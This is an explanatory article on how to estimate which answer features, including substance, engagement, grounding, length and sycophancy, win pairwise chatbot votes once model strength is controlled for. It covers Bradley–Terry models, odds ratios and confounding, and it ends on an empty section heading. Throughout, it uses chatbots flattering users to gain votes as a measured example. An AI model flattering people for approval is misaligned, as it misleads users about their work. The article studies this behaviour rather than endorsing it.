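# What wins a vote between two chatbots: separating substance, engagement, grounding and surface features from model strength

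## What a vote between two chatbots records

A pairwise vote is a person's choice between two answers, or two whole conversations, that anonymous chatbots produced in reply to the same messages. Websites and research companies collect many of these votes and use them to rank large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's text. Developers also train new models on these kinds of choices. A ranking shows which models people prefer, but not what they liked in the answers. Analysts try to find that out by scoring the answers for features such as length, flattery or completeness and estimating how much each feature raises the chance of a win. However, some models are better than others at nearly everything, and a feature that strong models happen to share will turn up in winning answers even if no voter cares about it. The main statistical task is to separate a feature's effect from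 the general quality of the model that shows it.

### A single vote

Suppose a home baker writes to two chatbots, "My sourdough comes out flat. I let it rise for four hours, and my kitchen is about 17 °C. What am I doing wrong?" Answer A says the rise was too short and recommends eight hours or more at that temperature. Answer B praises the question, then lists ten possible causes under bold headings, with the short rise seventh. The baker votes for Answer A.

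The model behind A may be the better one and would have won on most questions. Or the two models may be equally good, and A happened to pick up on the kitchen temperature this time. The vote also depends on the baker. Someone else might have liked the long list, and a less decided person might have called a tie. A single vote cannot separate these influences, but a large collection of votes can in part, because each model answers many questions, each feature appears in the answers of many models, and some people vote more than once.

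Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, runs a study called HUMAINE in which people talk to two anonymous models and compare them. *The State of HUMAINE*, a company report from June 2026 that was not peer reviewed, also splits a vote into three parts, but different ones: what is better, how the person judges, and whether the win was "earned" by a more effective answer or "bought" with length or flattery. Calling a win "earned" or "bought" requires a value judgement, because an analyst can learn from the votes that flattery attracts them but must decide separately that flattery is a bad reason to win.

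Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, formally model a voter who perceives some quality in each answer, rejects both if neither reaches a threshold, and otherwise prefers the better one. They examined 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet during 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes, which exclude ties and rejections of both answers, showed no trend. Voters became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who studies only decisive votes, but those votes cannot reveal a fault that both answers share.

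### How Arena collects votes

The votes in that study came from Chatbot Arena, a public website that grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley and has called itself Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side and votes for one of them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that an undecided visitor can continue the conversation or press "tie" or "both are bad". They chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get a large and varied public to use the same grading scale. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking.

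Arena mostly draws public models with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often. According to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena reweights the votes to correct for this when it calculates scores, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Arena makes no such correction for the voters, who choose to take part and ask whatever they like.

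### Win rates, odds and odds ratios

A model's win rate is the share of its decisive votes that it wins. If a hypothetical model, Birch, wins 60 of 100 decisive votes against another, Cedar, its win rate is 60%. Its odds are its wins divided by its losses, 60/40, or 1.5. An even match has odds of 1. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, which is 0.41 for Birch, −0.41 for Cedar and 0 for an even match.

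An odds ratio (OR) is the factor by which the odds change when another quantity rises by one unit. It comes from logistic regression, the standard method for outcomes with two possible values. Each coefficient is the change in log-odds for a one-unit increase in a variable, and raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026, *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*). A ratio of 1 means no association. A ratio above 1 means that more of the feature goes with more wins, and a ratio below 1 means that it goes with fewer.

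Odds ratios are easy to misread as changes in the win rate. An odds ratio of 1.28 does not mean 28% more wins. In an even match the chance of winning becomes OR/(1 + OR), which for 1.28 is 56.1%, or about six extra wins in every hundred votes. The gain shrinks when one side is already a strong favourite, because the ratio multiplies the odds and not the percentage:

| Odds ratio | Win chance from an even match (50%) | From a 75% favourite | From a 90% favourite |
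|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 52.8% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| 1.28 | 56.1% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 1.49 | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

Prolific reported the three ratios: 1.12 for sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts do not support) and 1.28 for substance, both adjusted for model strength, and 1.49 for substance without the adjustment. Even at the largest ratio, an answer with a one-unit lead still loses four in ten otherwise even matches. Ratios multiply, so an answer that leads by two units on a feature with a ratio of 1.28 has odds of 1.28 × 1.28, or 1.64, and wins an otherwise even match 62% of the time.

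### The Bradley–Terry model

To adjust for the strength of a model, an analyst needs a number for it. The usual source is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is much older than chatbots: Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a paper of 1929 and its formal statement to 1952. It gives each competitor one strength, *s*, and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the two strengths. In terms of probability:

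P(Birch beats Cedar) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_Birch − s_Cedar))

If Birch has a strength of 1.10 and Cedar 0.69, the difference is 0.41 and Birch wins 60% of the time, as in the example above. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every strength doesn't change the predictions. In practice, the analyst starts with the votes and searches for the strengths that make those votes most probable. The analyst can also use these strengths to predict results for pairs that were never compared. If a third model, Alder, gets a strength of 0 from its votes against Cedar, the formula predicts that Birch will beat it 75% of the time.

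HUMAINE's run to June 2026 covered 51 models, which form 1,275 possible pairs. The Bradley–Terry model describes all of these pairs with only 50 free numbers, but it assumes that the models have a single consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the standard case where this assumption fails. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

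A single strength per model also hides disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one imagined electorate, 60% of people rank them from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse, so f is the first choice of 40% and the last choice of everyone else. In another, made up of ten equal groups, every voter ranks f fourth. The two electorates produce identical results in every pairing, so the Bradley–Terry model returns the same ranking for both. Estimates of what people reward also average over voters, so a modest effect of flattery could come from a mild liking that everyone shares, or from a strong liking in some voters and a dislike in others.

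### Feature contrasts and standard deviations

A vote compares two answers, so the useful quantity is the feature contrast, which is answer A's score on a feature minus answer B's. If A scores 5 for substance and B scores 4, the substance contrast is +1. If A has 60 words and B has 240, the length contrast is −180. If both answers are the same length, the length contrast is zero, and the vote provides almost no evidence about whether longer answers tend to win.

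Points and words are not comparable units. An odds ratio per word would be very close to 1 even if length mattered a great deal, because one word is such a small difference. Analysts therefore usually divide each contrast by its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely it varies across the votes, and report the odds ratio per SD. For example, *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, a survey of academics about undeserved co-authorship, reports that each additional co-author multiplies the odds of an honorary author on a manuscript by 1.035. The SD is 2.78 co-authors, so the same relationship has an odds ratio of 1.10 per SD.

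The conversion makes the result depend on how much the feature varied. Suppose one extra point of substance always multiplies the odds of winning by 1.4. In a set of votes where the substance contrast has an SD of one point, the ratio per SD is 1.40. In another set, where the models are closer in quality and the SD is half a point, the ratio falls to 1.18, even though the voters' tastes are the same. This could easily matter for HUMAINE. In the study's academic paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had a language model score each conversation from 1 to 5 for whether the user's goal was met. The model gave 92.6% of the conversations a 4 or a 5, which leaves little room for large contrasts.

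Comparing two features needs the same care because, as *Sampling and sensitivity analyses tools (SaSAT) for computational modelling* notes, there is no reason why one SD of one variable should be comparable with one SD of another. A ratio of 1.28 for substance against 1.12 for sycophancy means that ordinary variation in substance among these answers goes with a larger change in the odds than ordinary variation in sycophancy does. It doesn't show which of the two a developer could exploit more easily. A developer might make a chatbot much more flattering with one line of instructions but need a year to make it much more useful.

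### Four families of features

The features that analysts score are numerous and overlapping. Four broad families cover most of them, and the baker's question can illustrate each one:

| Family | What it covers | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | How far the answer achieves what the user wanted | "The dough has not risen for long enough. Wait until it has grown by about half, then shape it." |
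| Engagement | How far the answer takes an active part in the conversation | "Probably too short a rise. Is the dough bubbly or dense when you shape it? That would tell us whether your starter is weak as well." |
| Grounding | How far the answer addresses the user's own situation | "Four hours is short for a kitchen at 17 °C. Give yours eight or more, or find it a warmer spot." |
| Surface features | Length, formatting and other properties that can change without changing what the answer says | The same advice under three bold headings, with a summary at the end |

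Grounding here does not mean citing sources, as it often does in writing about language models. Engagement is also ambiguous, since Petrova and colleagues use "user engagement" for the depth of the user's involvement, from a single question to a long collaboration. But HUMAINE sends every message to both models at once, so the user's side of the two conversations is identical, and only a score for what the models contribute can explain why one won.

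This grouping is an analyst's choice, and its categories overlap. Prolific measures substance on a five-point scale for goal achievement. The top score goes to a model that "was proactive and provided value beyond request", but proactive behaviour could equally count as engagement. Sycophancy and ungrounded confidence fit worst. Prolific places them with length among "the surface and affect axes", yet they can change the content of an answer. Removing a bold heading leaves the advice unchanged, whereas "your method is excellent" is a claim, and a false one if the loaf is flat. Replacing "this may be the cause" with "this is the cause" also changes the content. The argument for grouping these features with length is that a model can add any of them without helping the user further, which concerns their value more than their form.

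Voters' own ratings do not determine a grouping either. In a pilot study for HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues asked 514 people to rate models on 30 measures and looked for clusters in the ratings. Their planned set of five clusters failed because some were statistically indistinguishable. People who rated a model highly for getting the task done also rated it highly for reasoning. The team settled on four groups: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety. These cut across the four groups in the table.

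### What "within-model" means

A pooled odds ratio is an odds ratio computed over all votes, regardless of which models were competing. Suppose a strong model, Elm, wins 70 of 100 votes against a weak model, Fir, and Elm's answers are always more flattering by the same margin. The odds of the more flattering answer winning are then 70 to 30, or 2.33, even if no voter cared about flattery.

A within-model odds ratio measures a feature's association with winning after the regression accounts for the strengths of the competing models. The two answers in each vote still come from different models, despite the name, and Prolific's phrase "holding the matchup fixed" describes the idea better. Suppose Birch and Cedar meet in 200 votes and Birch wins 120. Birch wins 63 of the 100 votes in which its answer is the more flattering, and 57 of the 100 in which Cedar's is. The same two models meet in both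 halves, so Birch's greater strength cannot explain the difference. Birch's odds of winning are 1.70 in the first half and 1.33 in the second, a ratio of 1.28 in favour of the more flattering side. The votes between Elm and Fir add nothing to this estimate, because the same model was always more flattering, and by the same amount.

Medical studies face the same problem. Sidebotham and Jones simulated 400 patients on a heart-and-lung support machine and made chronic kidney disease more common among the older ones. When kidney disease was the only variable in the regression, it was associated with 2.03 times the odds of dying. When they added age, sex and the reason for treatment, the odds ratio fell to 1.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 2.30, which includes no effect. Part of the apparent effect of kidney disease came from age, just as the apparent reward for flattery came from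 Elm's general strength.

The Bradley–Terry version of this control holds the matchup fixed only approximately, because it uses one strength per model rather than a win rate for each pair. If Cedar beats Birch at poetry but loses at arithmetic, one strength per model cannot represent that difference, and the estimated effect of a feature common in poetry answers may include it instead.

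## How statistics separate an answer's features from the strength of its model

Analysts who estimate how much a feature adds to an answer's odds of winning treat the models that wrote the answers in one of four main ways. Their choice can lead to quite different odds ratios from the same votes.

### Four estimators

All four estimators predict the log-odds that answer A beats answer B. In the formulas, *x* is the feature contrast, *β* is its coefficient, and *s* is a model's strength. The feature's odds ratio is *e*^β.

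| Estimator | Log-odds that A wins | Treatment of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | βx | Ignores them |
| Model indicators | s_A − s_B + βx | Fits one strength per model together with β |
| Pair intercepts | a_AB + βx | Fits one free number for each pair of models |
| Two-step regression | (ŝ_A − ŝ_B) + βx | Fits the strengths first, without the feature, then holds them fixed |

Pooled regression produces the pooled odds ratio, so anything else that made the winners win can end up in β.

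With model indicators, the analyst adds feature contrasts to the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot gets a column in the data, which holds +1 when that chatbot wrote answer A, −1 when it wrote answer B and 0 otherwise. The regression then estimates all the strengths and β at once, as Arena's style control does for length and formatting. Fang and colleagues divide the features into static ones, which stay the same in every comparison, and dynamic ones, which change. The regression cannot separate the effect of a static feature from the chatbot's strength. If a chatbot ends every answer with the same offer of further help, the analyst cannot tell from the votes whether people like the offer or the chatbot. An answer's position on the screen is dynamic, and the analyst can add an intercept for it in case voters tend to pick the answer on the left.

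Giving each pair of models its own intercept removes the assumption that the models form a single ranking. The intercepts for Birch against Cedar and Cedar against Alder then place no constraint on the one for Birch against Alder. The usual method is conditional logistic regression, which compares each vote only with other votes on the same pair. Ordinary logistic regression with an intercept for every pair gives almost the same result when each pair has many votes, but it exaggerates β when each has only a few.

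Epidemiologists use the same design when they compare siblings to find out whether a medicine taken in pregnancy affects children. The mother took the medicine in one pregnancy and not in the other, so the genes and upbringing that the siblings share cannot explain a difference between them. *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison* (Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg, 2025) models this as a regression with one intercept per family. Subtracting the family's mean from each sibling's values removes that intercept. In a study of votes, each pair of models corresponds to a family, and each vote on that pair corresponds to a sibling.

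Two-step regression is the most convenient of the four methods because leaderboards already publish model strengths. Analysts enter the published difference in strength either as an offset, a term with its coefficient fixed at one, or as an ordinary covariate whose coefficient is estimated. Both versions tend to underestimate the feature's effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a strong model, Oak, beats a weak one, Pine, at odds of 2 to 1 when neither answer flatters the user. Flattery multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.2. The two models meet in 1,000 decisive votes, and exactly one answer flatters in each. The contrast is therefore +1 or −1, where one unit is the difference between an answer that flatters and one that doesn't.

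When Oak flatters, its odds rise to 2 × 1.2, or 2.4, and it wins 70.6% of the time. When Pine flatters, Oak's odds fall to 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, and Pine wins 37.5% of the time. These percentages don't depend on how often each model flatters.

Now suppose Oak flatters in 800 of the 1,000 votes and Pine flatters in the other 200. Oak's flattering answers win about 565 votes and Pine's win 75, for a total of 640. The pooled odds ratio is therefore 640 ÷ 360, or 1.78. An analyst who treats that ratio as the effect of flattery will far overstate it.

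If Pine flatters in 800 votes instead, it wins 300 of them, and Oak, which flatters in the other 200, wins 141 of those. Flattering answers then win 441 of the 1,000 votes, which gives a pooled odds ratio of 0.79. Flattery now appears to put voters off, although the voters like it as much as before. If Oak wrote about 38% of the flattering answers, the pooled ratio would be 1.00 and flattery would seem to have no effect.

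Comparing votes within the pair recovers the true value both times. Oak's odds are 2.4 when it flatters and 1.67 when Pine does, a ratio of 1.44. Between these two situations the contrast moves by two units, from −1 to +1, so the odds ratio per unit is the square root of 1.44, which is 1.2. (The ratio of 1.28 in the earlier example of Birch and Cedar also compared the two situations, and corresponds to 1.13 per unit.)

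Conditional logistic regression reaches the same result without estimating Oak's strength. Suppose Oak flatters in one vote and Pine flatters in another. The method compares the two ways Oak could win exactly one of them. The chance that Oak wins only the vote in which it flatters is 0.706 × 0.375, or 0.265. The chance that it wins only the other vote is 0.294 × 0.625, or 0.184. The ratio of the first chance to the second is again 1.44. If Oak were five times as likely to win as Pine, both chances would change but their ratio would not.

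The results for all four estimators are:

| | Oak flatters in 800 votes | Pine flatters in 800 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for flattering answers | 640 | 441 |
| Pooled regression | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| Model indicators | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Pair intercepts | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Two-step regression, offset | 1.13 | 1.12 |

Model indicators and pair intercepts give the same estimate here because two models form only one pair. That estimate equals the true value of 1.20 only on average. In a single run of 1,000 votes split 800 to 200, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.02 to 1.41, so even with a correct method it would be hard to show that flattery works at all. An even split would narrow the interval slightly, to about 1.05 to 1.37.

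Pooling inflates the apparent effect of a feature that strong models use more, and it hides or reverses the effect of one that weak models use more. The distortion grows with the difference in strength between the paired models, so it also depends on which models are paired. Suppose that in half of the 1,000 votes Oak faces Ash, a model as strong as Oak, instead of Pine. Flattering answers win 54.5% of the votes between Oak and Ash. If Oak still writes 80% of the flattering answers against Pine, the pooled odds ratio falls from 1.78 to 1.45, even though the voters, Oak and Pine haven't changed. If a website starts pairing its leading models with each other more often, the pooled effects of several features could shrink for this reason alone.

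### Why the strengths should not come first

In the example, the two-step analyst first fits strengths to the votes without considering flattery. When Oak flatters in 800 of the 1,000 votes, it wins 690, which gives it odds of 2.22 over Pine. Apart from flattery, its odds are only 2. The fitted strength already includes the votes Oak gained by flattering more often than Pine, so the analyst can't attribute those votes to flattery in the second step. The resulting estimate for flattery is 1.13.

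When Pine flatters more often, the first step gives Oak odds of only 1.79, and the second gives a ratio of 1.12. The error is towards no effect whichever model flatters more. Two-step regression therefore introduces a bias of its own, rather than just correcting part of the bias in the pooled ratio.

The average contrast gives the approximate size of that bias. From Oak's side, the contrast is +1 in 800 votes and −1 in 200, so it averages 0.6. The fitted strengths have already absorbed the part of the effect associated with this average, leaving about 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, and 64% of it is 0.117, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.12. In the extreme case, where Oak flatters in every vote and Pine in none, two-step regression returns an odds ratio of exactly 1. A regression with model indicators has no unique solution for the same votes, because the feature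 is static, so the analyst can at least see that the votes can't identify the effect.

Fitting the coefficient of the strength difference in the regression only partly helps. With two models, the difference is the same in every vote, so a fitted coefficient can shrink it from 2.22 back to 2 and recover 1.2. With fifty models, one coefficient rescales all the strengths together, which corrects the estimate only if the models' average use of flattery rises or falls in proportion to their strength. Some strong models will flatter a lot and others hardly at all, and a single coefficient cannot correct for both.

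Analysts can avoid the problem by fitting the strengths and the feature together. If they have access only to published strengths, they can subtract each pair's average contrast from the contrast in each of that pair's votes before the second step, as a sibling study subtracts the family mean. In the example, this subtraction brings the estimate back to about 1.2.

### Which votes a within-pair estimate describes

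Pair intercepts reduce the number of pairs that inform the estimate. Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, point out that a sibling comparison implicitly uses only families in which at least two siblings differ in the exposure or another covariate. Likewise, a pair of models adds nothing to the estimate if the contrast between them never changes, or if one of them won every vote. Of HUMAINE's 1,275 pairs, only those with enough variation would contribute to a within-pair estimate. If flattery sways votes more in some pairs than in others, the result describes the pairs that contribute and may not hold for the rest.

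Kristensen and colleagues raise a second difficulty, interference, which occurs when one sibling's exposure affects the other's outcome. The usual estimate then corresponds to an odd intervention that always gives the second sibling the opposite exposure. Interference may be rare in families, but it is unavoidable in pairwise votes, because every vote that Pine gains by flattering is one that Oak loses. The figure of 1.44 in the example is the effect of moving the flattery from Pine's answer to Oak's. Taking its square root assumes that removing flattery from Pine's answer helps Oak exactly as much as adding it to Oak's own. Votes in which neither answer flatters, or both do, can test this assumption, because Oak should win at 2 to 1 in either case. If flattery gained votes for Oak but did nothing for Pine, Oak would instead win at 1.67 to 1 when neither answer flatters and at 2.4 to 1 when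 both do.

### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Suppose Oak and Pine each flatter in 500 of the 1,000 votes. Flattery is now unrelated to strength, so strength doesn't confound the comparison. Flattering answers win about 540 votes, and the pooled odds ratio is 1.18, slightly below the true 1.20. If Oak were stronger, with odds of 9 to 1, the pooled ratio would be only 1.07.

Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. It arises because the same odds ratio changes the win rate less when one side is a heavy favourite. When Oak is a 9 to 1 favourite, flattery raises its chance of winning from 90% to 91.5% and Pine's from 10% to 11.8%. Averaged over both models, flattering answers win 51.6% of the votes, or odds of 1.07. The pooled votes therefore can't give an odds ratio of 1.2, even though flattery multiplies the odds by 1.2 in every vote.

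*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a much starker example. In its hypothetical randomised trial, a treatment multiplies each patient's odds of an outcome by 10, and patients differ widely on another variable that affects the outcome. At one value of that variable, the treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 4.7% to 33.2%, and at another from 88.1% to 98.7%. The odds ratio is 10 in both cases, but about 1.6 for the trial as a whole. Randomisation rules out confounding, and a larger trial would not close the gap, because the two odds ratios measure different things. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) had already stressed that noncollapsibility should be distinguished from confounding.

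Because odds ratios are noncollapsible, adding a variable that predicts the outcome always moves them away from 1 when there is no confounding. Noncollapsibility therefore cannot explain why Prolific's odds ratio for substance falls from 1.49 to 1.28 when the company adjusts for model strength, and if anything it made the fall smaller.

It also makes comparing odds ratios across studies risky. Daniel and colleagues note that each set of control variables defines a different odds ratio, so an estimate that controls for model strength and topic is a different quantity from one that controls for strength alone. Differences and ratios of probabilities don't have this problem. Pearce (2026) makes the same distinction between odds ratios and risk ratios in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*. For votes, the analyst can use the fitted regression to predict every result twice, once with the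 flattery in answer A and once with it in answer B, and then compare the average chances of winning. The resulting figure depends on which models were paired, but readers can see what it means.

### Errors in scoring

Features such as flattery cannot be measured exactly, so a person or a language model has to score each answer. The scorer will sometimes give different scores to answers that deserve the same one. These random errors pull the feature's estimated effect towards zero, and more strongly when the analysis controls for model strength.

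The reason is that the control removes real variation and leaves the error behind. Suppose the variance of a feature's scores has three equal parts: stable differences between models, real differences among the answers of one model, and random scoring error. Reliability is the real variance divided by the total. In pooled votes it is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A model-strength control takes away the stable differences between models, which leaves one part real variance and one part error, and a reliability of 0.50. (A contrast subtracts one score from another, which doubles all three parts and leaves the ratios unchanged.)

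Estimated coefficients shrink roughly in proportion to reliability. If the true odds ratio is 1.50, a pooled regression will give about 1.31 and a regression with model indicators about 1.22. Both figures are too low, and the second is lower because of lower reliability, not model strength. An analyst comparing them could easily conclude that model strength had inflated the first.

In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) simulated this mistake in sibling studies. In their simulated families, an exposure affected an outcome, and nothing the siblings shared confounded the relationship. They then added random error to the exposure and ran the usual analyses. When reliability was 0.7 and the siblings' measured exposures correlated at 0.4, about 90% of samples of 2,000 sibling pairs showed false evidence of family confounding at p < 0.05. When the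 reliability and the correlation were both 0.6, the sibling comparison estimated the effect as zero.

A short formula explains that last result. If *r* is the reliability of the scores and *c* is the correlation between the measured scores of two members of the same group, the reliability within the group is (r − c) ÷ (1 − c). With both at 0.6, the numerator is zero, and any remaining difference between the siblings is error. The formula applies to chatbots if *c* is the correlation between two answers from the same model. Features that depend mostly on which model wrote the answer, such as the use of headings or a warm tone, have a high *c*, so a within-model estimate for them needs very accurate scores. Counting headings by computer is accurate enough, but scoring warmth may not be.

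This matters most when an analyst compares features with one another. Length has a reliability of almost 1, since a program can count words without error, while a score for substance might have a reliability of 0.6. Controlling for model strength could then shrink the estimate for substance considerably and leave the one for length intact, even if voters care more about substance. To correct for this, the analyst needs to know how reliable the scores are among answers from the same model, which can be estimated by scoring the same answers repeatedly. Agreement measured over all answers overstates this reliability, because it includes differences between models, which are easier to score.

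Some scoring error is systematic. If a language model used as a scorer always gives one chatbot half a point too much, that error is part of the chatbot's average, and a control for model strength removes it. The control can therefore make some scores more trustworthy while making their random error more damaging.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder affects both the feature and the result, as age did in Sidebotham and Jones's simulated heart patients. A mediator is affected by the feature and in turn affects the result. Suppose people vote for flattering answers because flattery makes them feel understood. If an analyst asks voters how well each chatbot understood them and adds the ratings as a control, the estimated effect of flattery will drop to almost nothing, even though flattery still wins votes, because the control removes the part of the effect that comes from feeling understood.

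Model strength is harder to classify because it summarises how often a model wins, for whatever reason, and isn't a cause in the ordinary sense. When the feature being studied is flattery, most of those reasons are plausible confounders. For example, a company with good data and a large budget may produce a model that reasons well and also flatters, and the reasoning would win votes without the flattery. But if the feature is substance, it is itself one of the reasons a model is strong.

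Suppose that training a model to complete more of what users ask also reduces its factual errors, and that voters notice this improvement in accuracy but the substance score doesn't measure it. The improvement appears in all of the model's answers, so it becomes part of the model's strength. A within-model estimate misses it because it compares the model's better answers with its worse ones. The within-model odds ratio is too low for a developer who wants to know how many more votes the training would win, because the reduction in errors is a mediator and controlling for model strength removes its effect. If the question is instead whether people prefer the more complete of two equally accurate answers, errors are a confounder, and controlling for model strength is correct.

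Kristensen and colleagues mention the same problem in family studies, where a factor that differs between families can lie on the path from exposure to outcome. Analysts cannot use statistics to tell which case applies, because the votes would look the same in both. They have to argue from what is known about how companies build the models.

A regression with model indicators can still estimate the effect of substance correctly while controlling for strength. It does so if the scores are exact and one point of substance has the same effect whether it comes from a better model or from a good answer by an average model. The estimated strengths then contain only what other qualities add. Even in this ideal case, two-step regression removes the part of the effect that comes from a model's average level of substance, because its fitted strengths include the votes won that way.

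Subtracting the controlled estimate from the pooled one gives a difference that reflects more than the share model strength explains. Daniel and colleagues list noncollapsibility among the many objections to this "difference method", because the change mixes noncollapsibility with mediation. Scoring error also adds to the difference. A fall from 1.49 to 1.28 is therefore compatible with several combinations of these influences, and with quite different true effects of substance.

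Controlling for model strength also doesn't remove confounders that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a model tends to sound more confident when it is right. If correct answers win, confidence will appear to help even within a single model. Kristensen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a matched comparison can be more biased than an unmatched one when such confounders are present. For example, if half of the variation in confidence lies between models, and only the other half is associated with being right, removing the first half doubles the bias per unit of confidence. Scoring correctness too and adding its contrast to the regression corrects this bias to the extent that the scores are accurate.

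### Where one strength per model fails

Regressions with model indicators rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single strength per model is enough to predict the results between any two models. In the preprint *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, four independent researchers (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Arena's votes and found that it fails for closely related models.

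Their hypothesis comes from a much older debate about choice. Listeners might be split between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of a Beethoven symphony, because the choice is a matter of taste. But two recordings of the same symphony are nearly identical, so a slightly better performance can win most of the time. Two versions of one chatbot are like the two recordings of the same symphony. Their answers share so much that the few differences decide the vote, and the better version should win more often than its results against other models suggest.

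Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models by their relationship before looking at any votes. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier, *k*, so that the log-odds of a win became k × (s_A − s_B), with k set to 1 for unrelated models. A multiplier above 1 means that the votes are more one-sided than the strengths predict. The authors call such votes more "decisive", which is a different sense from a vote that names a winner. In 1.14 million votes without ties, from April 2023 to August 2024, they found:

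| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a rate of 70% to 76%. For example, based on results against other opponents, the large version of Meta's model Llama 3 should beat the small one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes.

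The finding is fairly robust. One check, which needs no fitted strengths, compared each pair's direct results with those implied by their results against shared opponents. The two agreed almost exactly for unrelated models, with a slope of 0.99, but the slope was 1.28 for versions of one model. Restricting the votes to English, to programming or to other topics changed little. Ties mattered more. Voters declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions, against 35% between unrelated models, and counting every tie as a separate outcome lowered the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. Votes from 2025 on newer models also gave multipliers above 1 for all three relationships, but these votes were far fewer, and the individual intervals reached or nearly reached 1. The estimate for versions also rests on only 17 pairs, from 12 families of models.

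The failure hardly affects rankings. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for relatives moved no model by more than three places. It could have more effect on the estimates for features. In the Llama example, the actual odds are 1.21 times the predicted odds, which is about the size of the flattery effect in the Oak and Pine example. If the larger model also writes longer answers, a regression with one strength per model may attribute some of its extra wins to length. Bakshi and colleagues tested the statistical model without feature contrasts, so it is unclear how much of the misfit would remain if they were included.

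Comparing related models may also directly exaggerate a feature's effect. One possible explanation for the multipliers is that each vote contains random noise, much of which cancels out when the answers are nearly alike. With less noise, any real difference counts for more, including a difference in flattery. If this is right, a feature with an odds ratio of 1.20 between unrelated models would have an odds ratio of about 1.28 between two versions of the same model. The 2025 votes offer some support, since pairs of answers with more similar wording had more one-sided results, and knowing the model family added almost nothing to this. In the 2024 votes, though, family still mattered after wording and formatting were accounted for.

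### Alternatives to one strength per model

Pair intercepts avoid the first of these problems because they use only the direct results between two models. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure a pair's win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points for related models, and adding more of them doesn't remove it. But collecting 260 direct votes for each of 1,275 pairs would take more than 330,000 votes.

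Even with plenty of votes, an analyst who uses pair intercepts must assume that a feature has the same odds ratio in every pair, and each intercept averages over topics. If Cedar beats Birch at poetry but loses at arithmetic, a single intercept for the pair can't represent that difference any better than two strengths could. The analyst can give each pair a separate intercept for each topic, but this divides the votes into still smaller groups. A practical compromise is to estimate the feature's effect twice, once with model indicators and once with pair intercepts for the pairs that have enough votes. If the two estimates are close, the result is probably not due to failures of the single ranking.

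Another approach keeps one strength per model and relaxes the rest of the formula. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) let the noise in two models' performance be correlated, so that some pairs can have more one-sided results than others. They also let the frequency of ties vary between pairs, after finding that the standard formulas for ties missed the observed numbers by more than 10%. But when Bakshi and colleagues tested this correlated-noise method and two other flexible ones on held-out votes, none improved the overall predictions by more than about 0.02%, and all did worse on pairs of models absent from the training data.

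*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) drops the formula and starts from the probability that people prefer one model's answer to another's for a given prompt, without assuming how the probabilities for different pairs are related. The analyst then chooses what a model's score should mean. One option is the model's average chance of beating the others. Another is the share of time a person would spend with the model if they kept switching between models according to these probabilities. A third is the model's strength in the Bradley–Terry model that comes closest to the actual log-odds, which equals the usual strength if the Bradley–Terry model is true.

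The analyst can estimate the probabilities with any machine-learning method, or even with a language model's guesses about how people would vote. Simply averaging these predictions would carry their errors into the scores, so Frauen and colleagues add a correction based on the observed votes, which also provides valid confidence intervals. The method requires that every pair has some chance of appearing for each kind of prompt, and that the choice of pair depends on nothing else that affects the vote.

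This solves the problem of ranking models when no single set of strengths fits. But it scores models rather than features of their answers, so it doesn't by itself give an effect for flattery or length. An analyst could define a feature's effect similarly, as the average change in the chance of winning when one answer has more of the feature and the prompt and the two models stay the same. That figure would not depend on a Bradley–Terry formula, and noncollapsibility would not affect it because it is a difference between probabilities. The answers compared would still differ in other ways, though. For example, a flattering answer may also be the more accurate one.

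## Open voting sites with controls for length and formatting

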